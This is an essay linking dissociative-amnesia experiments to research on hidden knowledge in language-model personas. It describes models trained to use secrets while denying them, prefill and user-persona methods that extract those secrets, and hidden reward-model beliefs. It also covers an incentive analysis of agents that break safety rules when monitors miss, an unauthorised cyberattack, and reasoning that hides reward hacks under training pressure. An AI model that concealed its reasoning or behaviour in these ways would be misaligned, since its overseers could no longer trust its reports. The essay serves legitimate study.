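Psychologists test inter-identity amnesia in patients with DID with tasks in which a hidden memory would affect something other than what the patient says. These tasks are also a good starting point for experiments on a language model's personas.

### Reaction times in an amnesic identity

By 2012, several experiments had found that memories pass between identities that report amnesia for each other. In one, patients learned a list of words, switched identity and learned another list. The new identity then recalled words from the first list, although it reported no memory of learning them. But the words had nothing to do with the patients' lives, and two case studies suggested that autobiographical memories might not pass between identities in the same way. Each case study covered one patient and relied on the identities' own reports.

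*Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally, 2012) tested memory for personal facts. Each patient chose one identity that remembered a traumatic past and another, the amnesic identity, that did not. Both identities answered 20 questions about things like their favourite food, best friend and primary school. The amnesic identity also tried to give the other identity's answers, and could leave blanks.

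Two weeks later, the amnesic identity did a concealed information task. She memorised three target words, such as "pancakes". Words then appeared on a screen one at a time, and she had 800 milliseconds to press "yes" for a target or "no" for anything else. The "no" words included her own identity's details, the other identity's details and irrelevant words. Because "no" was the right answer to all of these, she never had to say whether she recognised a detail. But people take longer to reject a personally meaningful word, because it catches their attention.

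Eleven patients took part. One found switching on demand too strenuous and another did not report amnesia for the details, which left nine. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, to reject each kind of word.

| Group | Irrelevant words | Other identity's details | Own details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (9) | 462 | 487 | 491 |
| Controls (27) | 449 | 452 | 480 |
| Simulators (23) | 471 | 497 | 525 |

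The patients took 26 milliseconds longer to reject the other identity's details than to reject irrelevant words, almost as long as they took for their own details. If the other identity's details had meant nothing to them, they should have rejected them as fast as the irrelevant words. The controls had no second identity, so their three "other identity" words were also irrelevant, and they rejected them at nearly the usual speed. This also rules out the explanation that the patients were slower because the other identity's details appeared half as often as each irrelevant word. That might have made the details slower to reject, but the controls had the same schedule and did not slow down.

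The experiment tested only nine patients, and the comparison meant to show that the test works, between responses to a person's own details and to irrelevant words, was not statistically significant for them (p = 0.10). The simulators' results are a bigger problem for explaining why patients deny the memory. The simulators were amateur actors who had invented two identities. The researchers explained the test to them and asked them to reject the other identity's details as quickly as irrelevant words, but they still slowed down by 26 milliseconds, the same as the patients. A slow response therefore doesn't show whether a patient sincerely fails to recognise a word or recognises it and hides the fact.

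The word might also have affected the patients without their being aware of it. Huntjens and colleagues reply that it should then have felt slightly familiar, but patients did not rate the other identity's details as significantly more relevant to them than irrelevant words. However, the average ratings were 3.7 and 2.6 on a nine-point scale, and with so few patients, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Unconscious influence would still be evidence against compartmentalisation, because a real barrier should block that too.

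### Recall, recognition and belief

Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, tested whether patients who can't recall another identity's experience can still recognise it. Twelve patients heard a story, for instance about feeding ducks in a park, and repeated each sentence in the first person. They then switched identity and heard a different story. About 45 minutes later, the first identity tried to recall both stories, then judged whether sentences came from either story. The table shows how much each group remembered of the story that the other identity had heard.

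| Group | Recalled | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8% | 35% |
| Actors pretending to have DID | 0% | 1% |
| People who had not heard that story | 0% | 2% |
| People who had heard both stories | 56% | 88% |

The patients accepted very few sentences that belonged to neither story, so they weren't just guessing "yes". They recognised more than the actors, who denied almost everything, but far less than people who had heard both stories. Some of this gap reflects generally poorer memory, because patients also recognised less of the story that the tested identity had itself heard (67 percent, compared with 84).

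The researchers repeated the test with things the participants had done, such as filling cups with water or folding a paper pointer. Patients recognised 38 percent of the other identity's activities, compared with 95 percent for people who had done everything themselves. The patients' scores varied widely, so the average may combine some who recognised most of the activities with others who recognised hardly any.

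Marsh and colleagues favour an explanation based on what patients believe about their memory. An identity that expects to find nothing may not search, which would impair recall more than recognition, because a recognition test supplies the item. Or it may retrieve the memory but attribute it to the other identity, which would be a judgement about source rather than a gap in memory. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not measure these beliefs, and its patients were stable enough to switch identities on request.

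The wider evidence for transfer is good. Bachrach and Huntjens report in a review that two decades of objective tests have repeatedly found it for events, facts and skills, whether the material was neutral or trauma-related. They conclude that patients' memory is intact but that their beliefs about it keep them from reporting what they remember. The role of beliefs has less direct support than transfer does. Huntjens is an author of the review and of both experiments described here, but a separate group replicated the word-list result in other patients.

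Supporters of the trauma model have a different kind of evidence. In *Dissociative identity state-dependent working memory in dissociative identity disorder*, Vissia, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) scanned the brains of 14 patients during a working memory task, in a neutral identity and in a trauma-related one. The patients had to respond when an item matched one from a set number of steps earlier. They missed more matches in the trauma-related identity. Sixteen healthy people simulating DID also slowed down by about 75 milliseconds in their pretend trauma identity, but did not miss more matches.

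Vissia and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that motivated people can easily simulate DID. But the simulators may not have known that missing matches was part of the role, and sociocognitive theorists don't generally claim that patients are consciously acting. Two left frontal areas of the brain were active in the patients' neutral identity but not in the trauma-related one. However, a direct comparison of the two identities found no significant difference in brain activity.

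The study did not test whether one identity knew what another had learned, so it provides no evidence about a barrier between them, even if identities differ in how well they hold information in mind. An identity with poor working memory might recall little of anything, including what another identity learned, which is a reason for any such test to also cover the identity's own details.

### Four reasons why knowledge may be missing

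When a persona of a language model says that it doesn't know something, the cause may be any of the following.

| Case | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The information is absent from the context | The persona appears in a new conversation with no saved memory | Read everything the model receives as input |
| It is present but unused | The model refuses to answer without ever calling up the answer | Change the information and see whether anything the model does changes |
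| It is used but unreported | The model gives advice suited to a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender | Change the information and see whether the behaviour changes but the denial does not |
| It has gone from the weights | A developer has trained the model to forget a fact | Teach the fact again and compare the speed of learning with that of a model that never knew it |

If a fact is absent from a model's weights, it is missing for every persona that runs on them. Absence therefore can't explain why one persona lacks knowledge that another has, though it could if an operator loads different weights for each persona. Absence is also easy to confuse with suppression. A model that never mentions a fact may still hold it, in which case it should relearn the fact faster than a model that started without it.

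A single denial looks the same in all four cases. Researchers have made the most progress in distinguishing knowledge that is present but unused from knowledge that is used but unreported, mainly by training models to keep secrets that the researchers know.

### Secrets that a model uses but denies

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One, a version of Gemma 2 9B, gave hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never said it. Another version of Gemma answered personal questions as though the user were always a woman, or always a man. The third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but would not reveal its contents.

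The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. When asked for hints about a word of its choice, the hint-giving model kept choosing the secret one. The gender model chose answers that suited the user's assumed gender, even on questions that gave no clue to it. The training data did not explicitly state either secret, so the models must have inferred them from examples.

A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. When the secret-keeping model refused a direct question, its reply gave the auditor no clues. Two methods that supplied the opening words of a turn worked much better. One prefilled the Assistant's reply with "My secret is:". The other had the model write the user's next line instead of the Assistant's, starting from words such as "Yes, it's:". With either method, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, both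 with the encoded instruction and with the gender model, where guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time.

The idea of having the model write the user's line came from an earlier auditing experiment by Samuel Marks and others. They suggested that training a model to keep a secret mainly affects the Assistant, so the same model might reveal the secret when playing the user. This is the closest result so far to one persona telling what another denies. But the Assistant also revealed the secret when given a different opening for its reply (a prefill), so it can't have lacked the knowledge. The training seems to have taught the model to begin replies with a refusal, which a prefill skips.

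Both methods worked less well for the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Asking for the word in another language improved the results. A developer who checked only for the English word might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the concept.

The researchers also examined the models' internals with sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which reads word predictions from intermediate layers. Both methods helped the auditor. In one example, the gender model's reply was that it had no information about the user's gender, while its activations strongly indicated "female". The researchers chose that example for clarity, and at other times one of their methods produced words for both genders.

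These methods did worse than prefills on direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without calling up its secret, especially the secret word, so in many replies the secret wasn't in the activations to be found. The model still had the knowledge and used it whenever it gave a hint, but didn't use it in those replies. A denial therefore doesn't always hide an active memory, just as a patient who doesn't search for a memory isn't necessarily holding it back.

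Trained secrets may also be unusually easy to find. In an earlier draft, the training data for the two Gemma models contained little besides the secret. This biased the models' activations towards it and made the internal methods look better than they were. The researchers fixed this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated chat. A secret acquired over long, ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to detect.

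The earlier auditing experiment, from 2025, involved a more elaborate secret. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the model in that experiment learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs.

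*Diff Mining* looks for the effects of such training in the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Tokens that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one of the false beliefs) and "AI" (the theme that connects all 52). So the beliefs affected the model's token scores even though it had learned to hide them. This doesn't show that a particular belief was active when the model denied having it.

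### Knowledge that depends on a trigger

The Llama model with the encoded instruction receives a prompt containing an ordinary question and a string in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. The string might tell it to answer in Polish or in three sentences. The model follows the instruction but won't reveal what the string means. Without the string there is no instruction to follow, so the specific secret is in the context, while the tendency to decode and conceal such strings is in the weights.

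Other researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a trigger, such as a password. The behavior resembles that of a person who can do something only after switching identities. But the trigger could either give the model access to the ability or turn off a learned habit of failing. If the model performs well without the password when the start of its answer is written for it (a prefill), the ability was already available.

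Developers may create such a dependence by accident. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for finishing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In simplified form, if it earns $r_v$ by breaking the rule and $r_s$ by keeping it, the monitor catches it with probability $p$, and the penalty is $c$, then training favours breaking the rule when

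$$r_v - pc > r_s$$

Suppose that breaking a safety rule earns 10 but carries a 20 percent chance of a penalty of 15, while keeping it earns 6. Breaking the rule returns 7 on average, so training rewards the violation. Baum argues that if the agent can also tell this kind of training from alignment training, it can learn to respect safety rules only during alignment training. It might then explain a rule well when asked but ignore it while carrying out a task.

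Baum's example is the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack despite safety instructions that it seemed to understand. The argument concerns incentives and doesn't establish what happened inside that model. On Baum's account, the agent uses its knowledge of the rule in both settings, to follow the rule in one and to get around it in the other, so giving it more information about the rule would not help.

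### Shortcuts missing from a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. In October 2026, Google described what happened when a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to this reasoning in a training run. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write while reasoning.

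Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

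If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46 and the mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, but written much less about each one. A reader who counted hacking words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run, the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. However, hiding the reasoning from that process may not always be enough to prevent this. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on models in simple artificial environments, found that penalising a model for mentioning its cheating in the final answer also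 removed the mention from its reasoning.

The number of hacks counted as unmentioned depends on what counts as a mention. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which studies deception that models don't put into words, used a model to judge whether reasoning referred to a hidden goal. Explicit references counted, such as a decision not to mention something or a password that unlocks different behaviour, but mere caution did not. Under a looser rule, fewer cases would count as unmentioned, so the shares of unmentioned cases in two studies are comparable only if both use the same rule.

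In Google's result, the model's solution contains the hack, so the model is using information that it doesn't report. The result doesn't involve two personas, but it shows that training can change how a model describes its behaviour without stopping the behaviour. A persona's denial may therefore reflect which answers training rewarded.

### A concealed information task for personas

A researcher could test for a barrier between personas by adapting the task that Huntjens and colleagues gave to patients. The model plays a librarian, then a lighthouse keeper, and then the librarian again, in one conversation. Each persona receives three details, such as a password, a pet's name and a favourite food. The researcher draws these at random, because the model could otherwise guess that a lighthouse keeper likes fish. When the model returns to the librarian, the prompt says that the librarian remembers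 nothing of the keeper.

B then memorises three target words, and the researcher asks about one word at a time: is this a target? As in the original task, "no" is the right answer for the keeper's details, for the librarian's own details and for irrelevant words. A model does the same amount of computation for every token, so it has no useful reaction time. The researcher can instead measure how firmly it rejects a word $w$:

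$$m(w) = \log p(\text{no} \mid w) - \log p(\text{yes} \mid w)$$

If a word's earlier appearance makes it seem familiar, the model should reject it less firmly. If $\bar{m}_0$, $\bar{m}_A$ and $\bar{m}_B$ are the averages for irrelevant words, A's details and B's own details, the amount of transfer is

$$T = \frac{\bar{m}_0 - \bar{m}_A}{\bar{m}_0 - \bar{m}_B}$$

$T$ is 0 if B treats A's details like irrelevant words and 1 if it treats them like its own. For example, averages of 6, 4.5 and 4 give a $T$ of 1.5/2, or 0.75. The same calculation on the reaction times from 2012 gives 0.88 for the patients and 0.10 for the controls.

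The researcher needs three comparisons to interpret the score:

- Each word should serve as A's detail in some runs and as an irrelevant word in others, so that no word's ordinary associations affect the result.
- In some runs, the researcher should stop the model from drawing on A's turns when it processes anything later. This creates a real barrier, and $T$ should fall to about 0.
- In other runs, the prompt should say that the librarian overheard the keeper and is pretending not to have. This is the equivalent of the simulators.

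| Result when B denies knowing A's details | What it would show |
|---|---|
| $T$ is close to 1 | A's details affect B as much as B's own do, so there is no barrier and the amnesia is only in what B says |
| $T$ is clearly between 0 and 1 | Some information gets through, but the role or the change of speaker weakens its effect |
| $T$ is close to 0, as with the artificial barrier | A's details have no detectable effect on B in this task |
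| B's own details don't differ from irrelevant words | The test is too insensitive to show anything |

A score near 0 would be the most interesting result, because neither the dissociative reading nor the played-character reading predicts a barrier within one conversation. The researcher would then need to test whether the information was still available. If a prefill such as "The keeper's password is" gets the correct password from B, the information was present but unused. If B fails but the model succeeds when it plays the keeper again, that would be the best evidence yet for compartmentalisation in a language model. If the model fails even as the keeper, it has lost the detail, and the change of persona did not cause the failure.

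A score near 1 would not establish what B knows, because the keeper's password might affect B only by having appeared earlier in the text. The researcher could then ask B to guess the password from two words that appeared equally often in the keeper's turns, the real password and the name of the keeper's dog. If B chooses the password more often than chance, it has access to what the word meant as well as to the word.

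The score also can't show whether B is lying, since the patients and the simulators slowed down by the same amount. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) can detect deception that the model doesn't put into words. A researcher could apply such a probe to the librarian who has forgotten and to the one who is pretending. If it detected deception only in the one who is pretending, the model would be representing the other as sincere, even if the keeper's password affected both equally.

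## Whether contradictory answers show an inner conflict

A persona that denies hearing another persona's password is at least consistent while it speaks, whereas in answer thrashing a single persona contradicts itself every few lines.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an example from training. The model was calculating the area $S$ of a triangle and reached $-\frac{1}{2}S = -12$, which makes the area 24, but it wrote 48. It flagged this as odd, redid the multiplication and got 24, then gave 48 as its final answer. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident," apologized and wrote 48 again. After writing in capitals that the answer was 24, it wrote that a demon had possessed it and that it should accept 48 and move on. It went back to 24, then to 48, and finally wrote that it would type 48 because its fingers were possessed. Its reply derives 24 in one line but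 puts 48 in the answer box.

The model writes 24 when it does the multiplication or has just caught a mistake, and it tends to write 48 when it states the answer afresh. The first 48 is an exception because it comes in the middle of the calculation.

### How training produced the 48

In this stage of training, the model attempts a problem, a grader compares its final answer with a stored one, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. The stored answer for this triangle was wrong, so the model received a higher reward for 48 than for 24. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong stored answers.

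In the simplest version of such training, the change to the model's parameters $\theta$ after it gives answer $y$ to problem $x$ is

$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward. If 48 earns 1, 24 earns 0 and the average is 0.2, training pushes the probability of a 48 up with a weight of 0.8 and that of a 24 down with a weight of 0.2. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the reasoning was sound. Correct arithmetic doesn't lead to 48, so training probably strengthens a shortcut from the wording of the problem to the number. Meanwhile, problems with correct stored answers keep rewarding good arithmetic. Anthropic's actual method is no doubt more elaborate, but any method that rewards only the final answer is open to this mistake.

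Anthropic found signs of the shortcut inside the model. Its researchers drew an attribution graph, an estimate of which internal features contributed to an output and by what route. For one of the 48s, the graph led back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Its description of the activations for a token in the problem statement mentioned a classic geometry problem and included the words "the standard answer is 48". Oracles can produce plausible but wrong descriptions, but this description is consistent with the graph and with the known error in the training data.

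### Thrashing in later models

Anthropic saw the same behaviour while training Claude Mythos Preview, in roughly 0.01 percent of transcripts, about 70 percent less often than in Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right answer. Occasionally it stopped without an answer and returned something empty, such as a list with no items.

In the newer cases, Mythos Preview also thrashed over variable names in code, where no stored answer was involved. It would try to write one name, write another, notice and try again. Because of these cases, Anthropic now thinks that any memorised sequence can cause thrashing, and that wrongly labelled answers are only one source of such sequences.

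Later system cards count related behaviour under other headings. Anthropic tracked how often Claude Opus 5 committed to an answer and then changed it at least ten times. This never happened in more than 4 percent of transcripts at any point in training, whereas the share for Opus 4.8 had exceeded 10 percent early in training. In one case, Opus 5 switched 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5 on a probability problem, with many exclamations in capitals. This resembles thrashing, but Opus 5 was undecided because the problem was ambiguous and it had an argument for each answer, whereas Opus 4.6 had no argument for 48.

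Uncertainty and frustration can also vary separately. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 was prone to long, anxious uncertainty during training, while Mythos 5 was not especially uncertain but had more outbursts of frustration. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports slightly less expressed distress in post-training than in other recent models, but does not link the change to thrashing.

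### What the emotion features establish

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Lee and colleagues used to look for symptoms, to look for emotion in the Opus 4.6 transcripts. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. A feature for self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping, was also active in many cases, and a frustration feature was active in some.

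None of these features is specific to thrashing. Anthropic found the panic feature in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, and estimated that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5 percent of training episodes. If that figure is comparable to the estimate of 3 in 10,000 for thrashing, at least fourteen out of fifteen episodes with the panic feature involved no thrashing. The frustration feature was also active when Opus 4.6 was stuck on an integral, repeatedly arriving at the equation $I = I$ rather than switching between two answers.

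Anthropic averaged the activity along Mythos Preview's emotion directions over 40 examples of thrashing. Activity for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed and fell back when it recovered. Activity for "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern. The timing suggests that the negative emotions didn't cause the first error, though they might help prolong the thrashing.

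Researchers make an emotion direction much as Lindsey made concept vectors. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and then removed the main patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

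The resulting directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" direction rose, most clearly right before the reply, although the user sounded equally cheerful.

The directions also affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". The directions influenced rates of blackmail,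 sycophancy and reward hacking too.

Changing an emotion feature can change what a model does. These features track whichever emotion is relevant to the current words, and Sofroniew and colleagues did not find a lasting mood. They trained a separate classifier to find a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker hid it or was discussing something else. It did well on dialogues like its training data, but on ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. If the model keeps track of a character's mood, it may do so by looking back at earlier text when needed. A high "outraged" reading throughout an episode of thrashing therefore means that outrage was relevant to one sentence after another, as expected when the sentences are in capitals.

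They also state that these "functional emotions" don't imply any subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions how closely they resemble human emotions. It argues that human emotions have variable signatures in the brain, whereas Claude's representations are consistent and discrete. Emotions in animals and people also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, rather than only altering output.

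The same emotions also appear without any inner conflict, which is a more basic limit on using them as evidence of one. Mythos Preview once tried a broken software tool 847 times and got no output. Anthropic saw "frustrated" peak early, "desperate" build slowly and "sorry" rise as the model drafted its apology. To test whether emotion contributes to thrashing, researchers could add the "calm" direction mid-episode and compare how soon the model recovers with and without it.

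The features may still help engineers detect problems. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* suggests that "psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could work for language models. Anthropic's staff already do something similar, and have sometimes found badly posed training tasks by following signs of negative emotion. An engineer who finds a wrong stored answer this way can correct it.

### Trying not to think of something

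People also have unwanted thoughts that keep coming back. In 1978, the psychologists Rachman and de Silva reported that about 80 percent of people without a disorder had intrusive thoughts, often similar in content to clinical obsessions. Patients had the thoughts more often, found them more distressing and had more trouble dismissing them.

People often try to push an unwanted thought away. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to talk aloud for five minutes without thinking of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. They did so more than once a minute. When they were then free to think of the bear, they thought of it more than students who had been thinking about it from the start.

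Wegner later explained this with two processes. One is a deliberate search for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other automatically checks whether the unwanted thought has returned, which requires keeping the thought in some form. When a person is tired or busy, the search weakens but the check continues, so trying to suppress the thought can make it more accessible.

Lindsey ran a loosely similar experiment on Claude models. He asked a model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials he told it not to think about the word. He then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence matched the word's concept vector, using vectors for other unrelated words as a baseline. As in the J-space experiment, telling the model not to think about the word produced a weaker match than telling it to, but the match was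 still above the baseline. All the models he tested showed this pattern. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked much like an instruction. Merely putting the word in a positive or negative phrase produced a smaller difference or none.

The result fits Wegner's finding that suppression only partly works, but it doesn't show the ironic rebound, in which a suppressed thought later returns more often. It also doesn't require a process that checks for the forbidden word. Lindsey suggests that some parts of the model carry earlier words forward fairly indiscriminately, so any word in the prompt would leave a trace. To look for a rebound, a researcher could let the model write freely after the copying task and count mentions of aquariums, with a comparison group whose prompt mentioned the word but gave no instruction about it. Making the sentence harder to copy would test whether the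 model has an equivalent of mental load.

In Opus 4 and 4.1, the trace of the word had faded to the baseline by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote. Thrashing differs because Opus 4.6 wrote 48 in its output, rather than only having it in its activations while writing something else.

### Intrusion, insertion and repetition

A third pattern from psychology, perseveration, involves behaviour more than thought. A person repeats a response that no longer fits, sometimes while knowing it's wrong. This occurs after damage to the frontal lobes and in ordinary small children. In a 1996 study, Philip Zelazo and colleagues had three-year-olds sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then asked them to switch to another, such as shape. Most kept sorting by the old rule, even though they could say where the cards should go under the new one.

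| Pattern | What fits the Opus 4.6 case | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive thought | The model rejects 48 but still describes writing it as its own doing | People with obsessions seldom act on them, whereas 48 became the final answer |
| Thought insertion | The model blames a demon | It blames the demon for what it types, and seldom stops saying "I" |
| Perseveration | The model repeats an answer just after working out that it's wrong | The first 48 repeats nothing in the transcript, because the habit comes from training |

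Perseveration fits best, mainly because a person who perseverates can know the right answer and still fail to produce it. The demon resembles thought insertion less than it first appears to. Patients with schizophrenia who feel that an outside force moves their hands have a related but different symptom, and neither symptom consists of making an arithmetic error and being annoyed by it.

### Two agents or two computations

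The transcript reads like an argument between someone who wants 24 and someone who wants 48. If this were literally true, the model would contain at least two agents, where an agent is something that pursues an outcome by whatever means are available. Alternatively, two computations inside one network may favour different next tokens without either pursuing an outcome.

People show the second kind of conflict too. Someone asked to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue answers slowly and sometimes says "red", because reading the word and seeing the colour prompt different responses. Nobody takes this as evidence that the person contains two separate agents.

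A little arithmetic shows how far two computations can go. Suppose the memorised shortcut adds $m$ to the model's score for 48 and the reasoning adds $r$ to its score for 24. If nothing else separates the two, then

$$\frac{p(48)}{p(24)} = e^{\,m-r}$$

With $m = 5$ and $r = 4$, the model writes 48 about 73 percent of the time. Immediately after "(-12)(-2) =", the reasoning has much more influence. If $r$ rises to 8 there, the chance of a 48 falls to about 5 percent. This would produce roughly the pattern in the transcript, with 24 in the multiplication and 48 in the stated answer, without any change of mind inside the model. Once a 48 appears next to a derivation of 24, the model is likely to write a correction. It then states the answer again, with about the same chance of writing 48 as before. Earlier 48s may even raise that chance, because language models tend to repeat what is already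 in the text. Real networks don't simply add up two scores, but this sketch roughly reproduces the pattern without a second agent inside the model.

The explanations predict different results in three experiments:

| Experiment | Two computations | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the pathway from the problem to "48" | The model settles on 24, and the complaints stop | The agent that wants 48 finds another route, for instance by arguing for it or altering an earlier step |
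| Change the topic | The pull towards 48 disappears, though it may survive new numbers in the same wording | The agent pursues its aim in other tasks, where it may favour other answers |
| Ask the model why it wrote 48 | The explanation is a plausible story that changes with the phrasing of the question | The agent behind 48 can give reasons, and gives the same ones each time |

The experiments could support the existence of a second agent more easily than they could rule one out. If suppressing the pathway stopped the thrashing, a defender could still call the pathway an agent, but it would be one in name only if all it did was raise the score of one number on one problem. If the model kept writing 48, that would not prove a second agent exists, because training may have stored the answer in more than one place. It would be stronger evidence if the model switched to a new method of promoting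 48, such as a misleading argument that had not appeared before.

Anthropic has traced the pathway in one transcript but doesn't report switching it off. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did thrash in other kinds of task, but over the sequence it had apparently memorised in each, and a variable name and the area of a triangle have no obvious aim in common. Separate memories would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive. There was no controlled test that varied the wording of a single problem to see when the pull disappeared.

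A failed safeguard provides more direct evidence. Anthropic wanted to keep Mythos 5 from helping people build rival language models, and early prototypes of the safeguard modified the model's capabilities while it ran. According to Anthropic, deployed copies of the model then failed repeatedly at reasoning and showed apparent distress, in a way "qualitatively similar" to answer thrashing. The version of the safeguard that Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress, and Anthropic has since replaced it with one that passes such requests to a less capable model. The interference in the prototypes came from a mechanism the engineers had built, not from an agent. Anthropic gives no transcripts, so it's hard to judge how close the resemblance to answer thrashing was. Still, the case suggests that a model can behave as if something were fighting it when the cause is an engineered mechanism.

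None of this settles whether anything in a network besides the Assistant has goals. It means that thrashing is poor evidence for such goals.

### What the "demon" remark reports

Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 about thrashing in interviews before release. One instance answered that the model's computation was "being overridden by something external to its reasoning", and called the situation a candidate for genuinely bad experience. It described knowing what is right and being unable to act on it. The instance was not recalling an episode, because a model in a new conversation has no memory of its training episodes. It may also have drawn on drafts of the system card, which Anthropic had shown to some of the instances it interviewed. Its answer leaves unclear whether the model was in conflict with itself. The pull towards 48 lies outside the chain of reasoning, but it comes from the same network,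 which learned it by the same method that taught it to reason.

The demon remark at least comes from the episode itself. It is partly right, since something other than the arithmetic was making the model write 48. But by then the text contained several correct derivations and several wrong answers, so any reader could have inferred this. By Lindsey's standard, a model that infers something about itself from its own output is not introspecting.

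The rest of the remark seems borrowed from human writing, since the model has no fingers. People who keep making the same typing error joke that their hands or their keyboard are possessed, and the model had plenty of such jokes to learn from. The feature for admissions of mistyping also suggests that the network was processing the episode as a familiar kind of text about typing errors. If so, the demon is like the blue blazer of the vending machine manager, a detail that suits a human character. Neither point is conclusive, because a model could in principle detect the pull and then describe it in borrowed words, as people do with most of their feelings.

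The model's sense that 48 was an accident may not come from checking its earlier activity for that number. In the *bread* experiment, Opus 4.1 tended to accept an inserted word as its own if the matching concept had been active beforehand. In the triangle problem, the "say 48" feature was active from the beginning, yet Opus 4.6 kept disowning the number. Perhaps the written derivation of 24 outweighed the feature, or perhaps a tendency to say a number differs from an intention to give it as the answer.

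A researcher could test whether the model's remarks about possession depend on the mechanism behind its wrong answer by choosing a problem for which it has memorised nothing, editing wrong answers into its reasoning at the same places and letting it continue. If the model mentioned demons and possessed fingers just as often, the remarks would depend on the text alone. The opposite test would keep the Opus 4.6 transcript word for word up to the line before the demon and suppress the "say 48" pathway both while the model reads the transcript and while it continues it. The demon should then disappear if the model had been reporting a real pull, but still appear if it had been completing a familiar scene, even though the model would now have no trouble writing 24.
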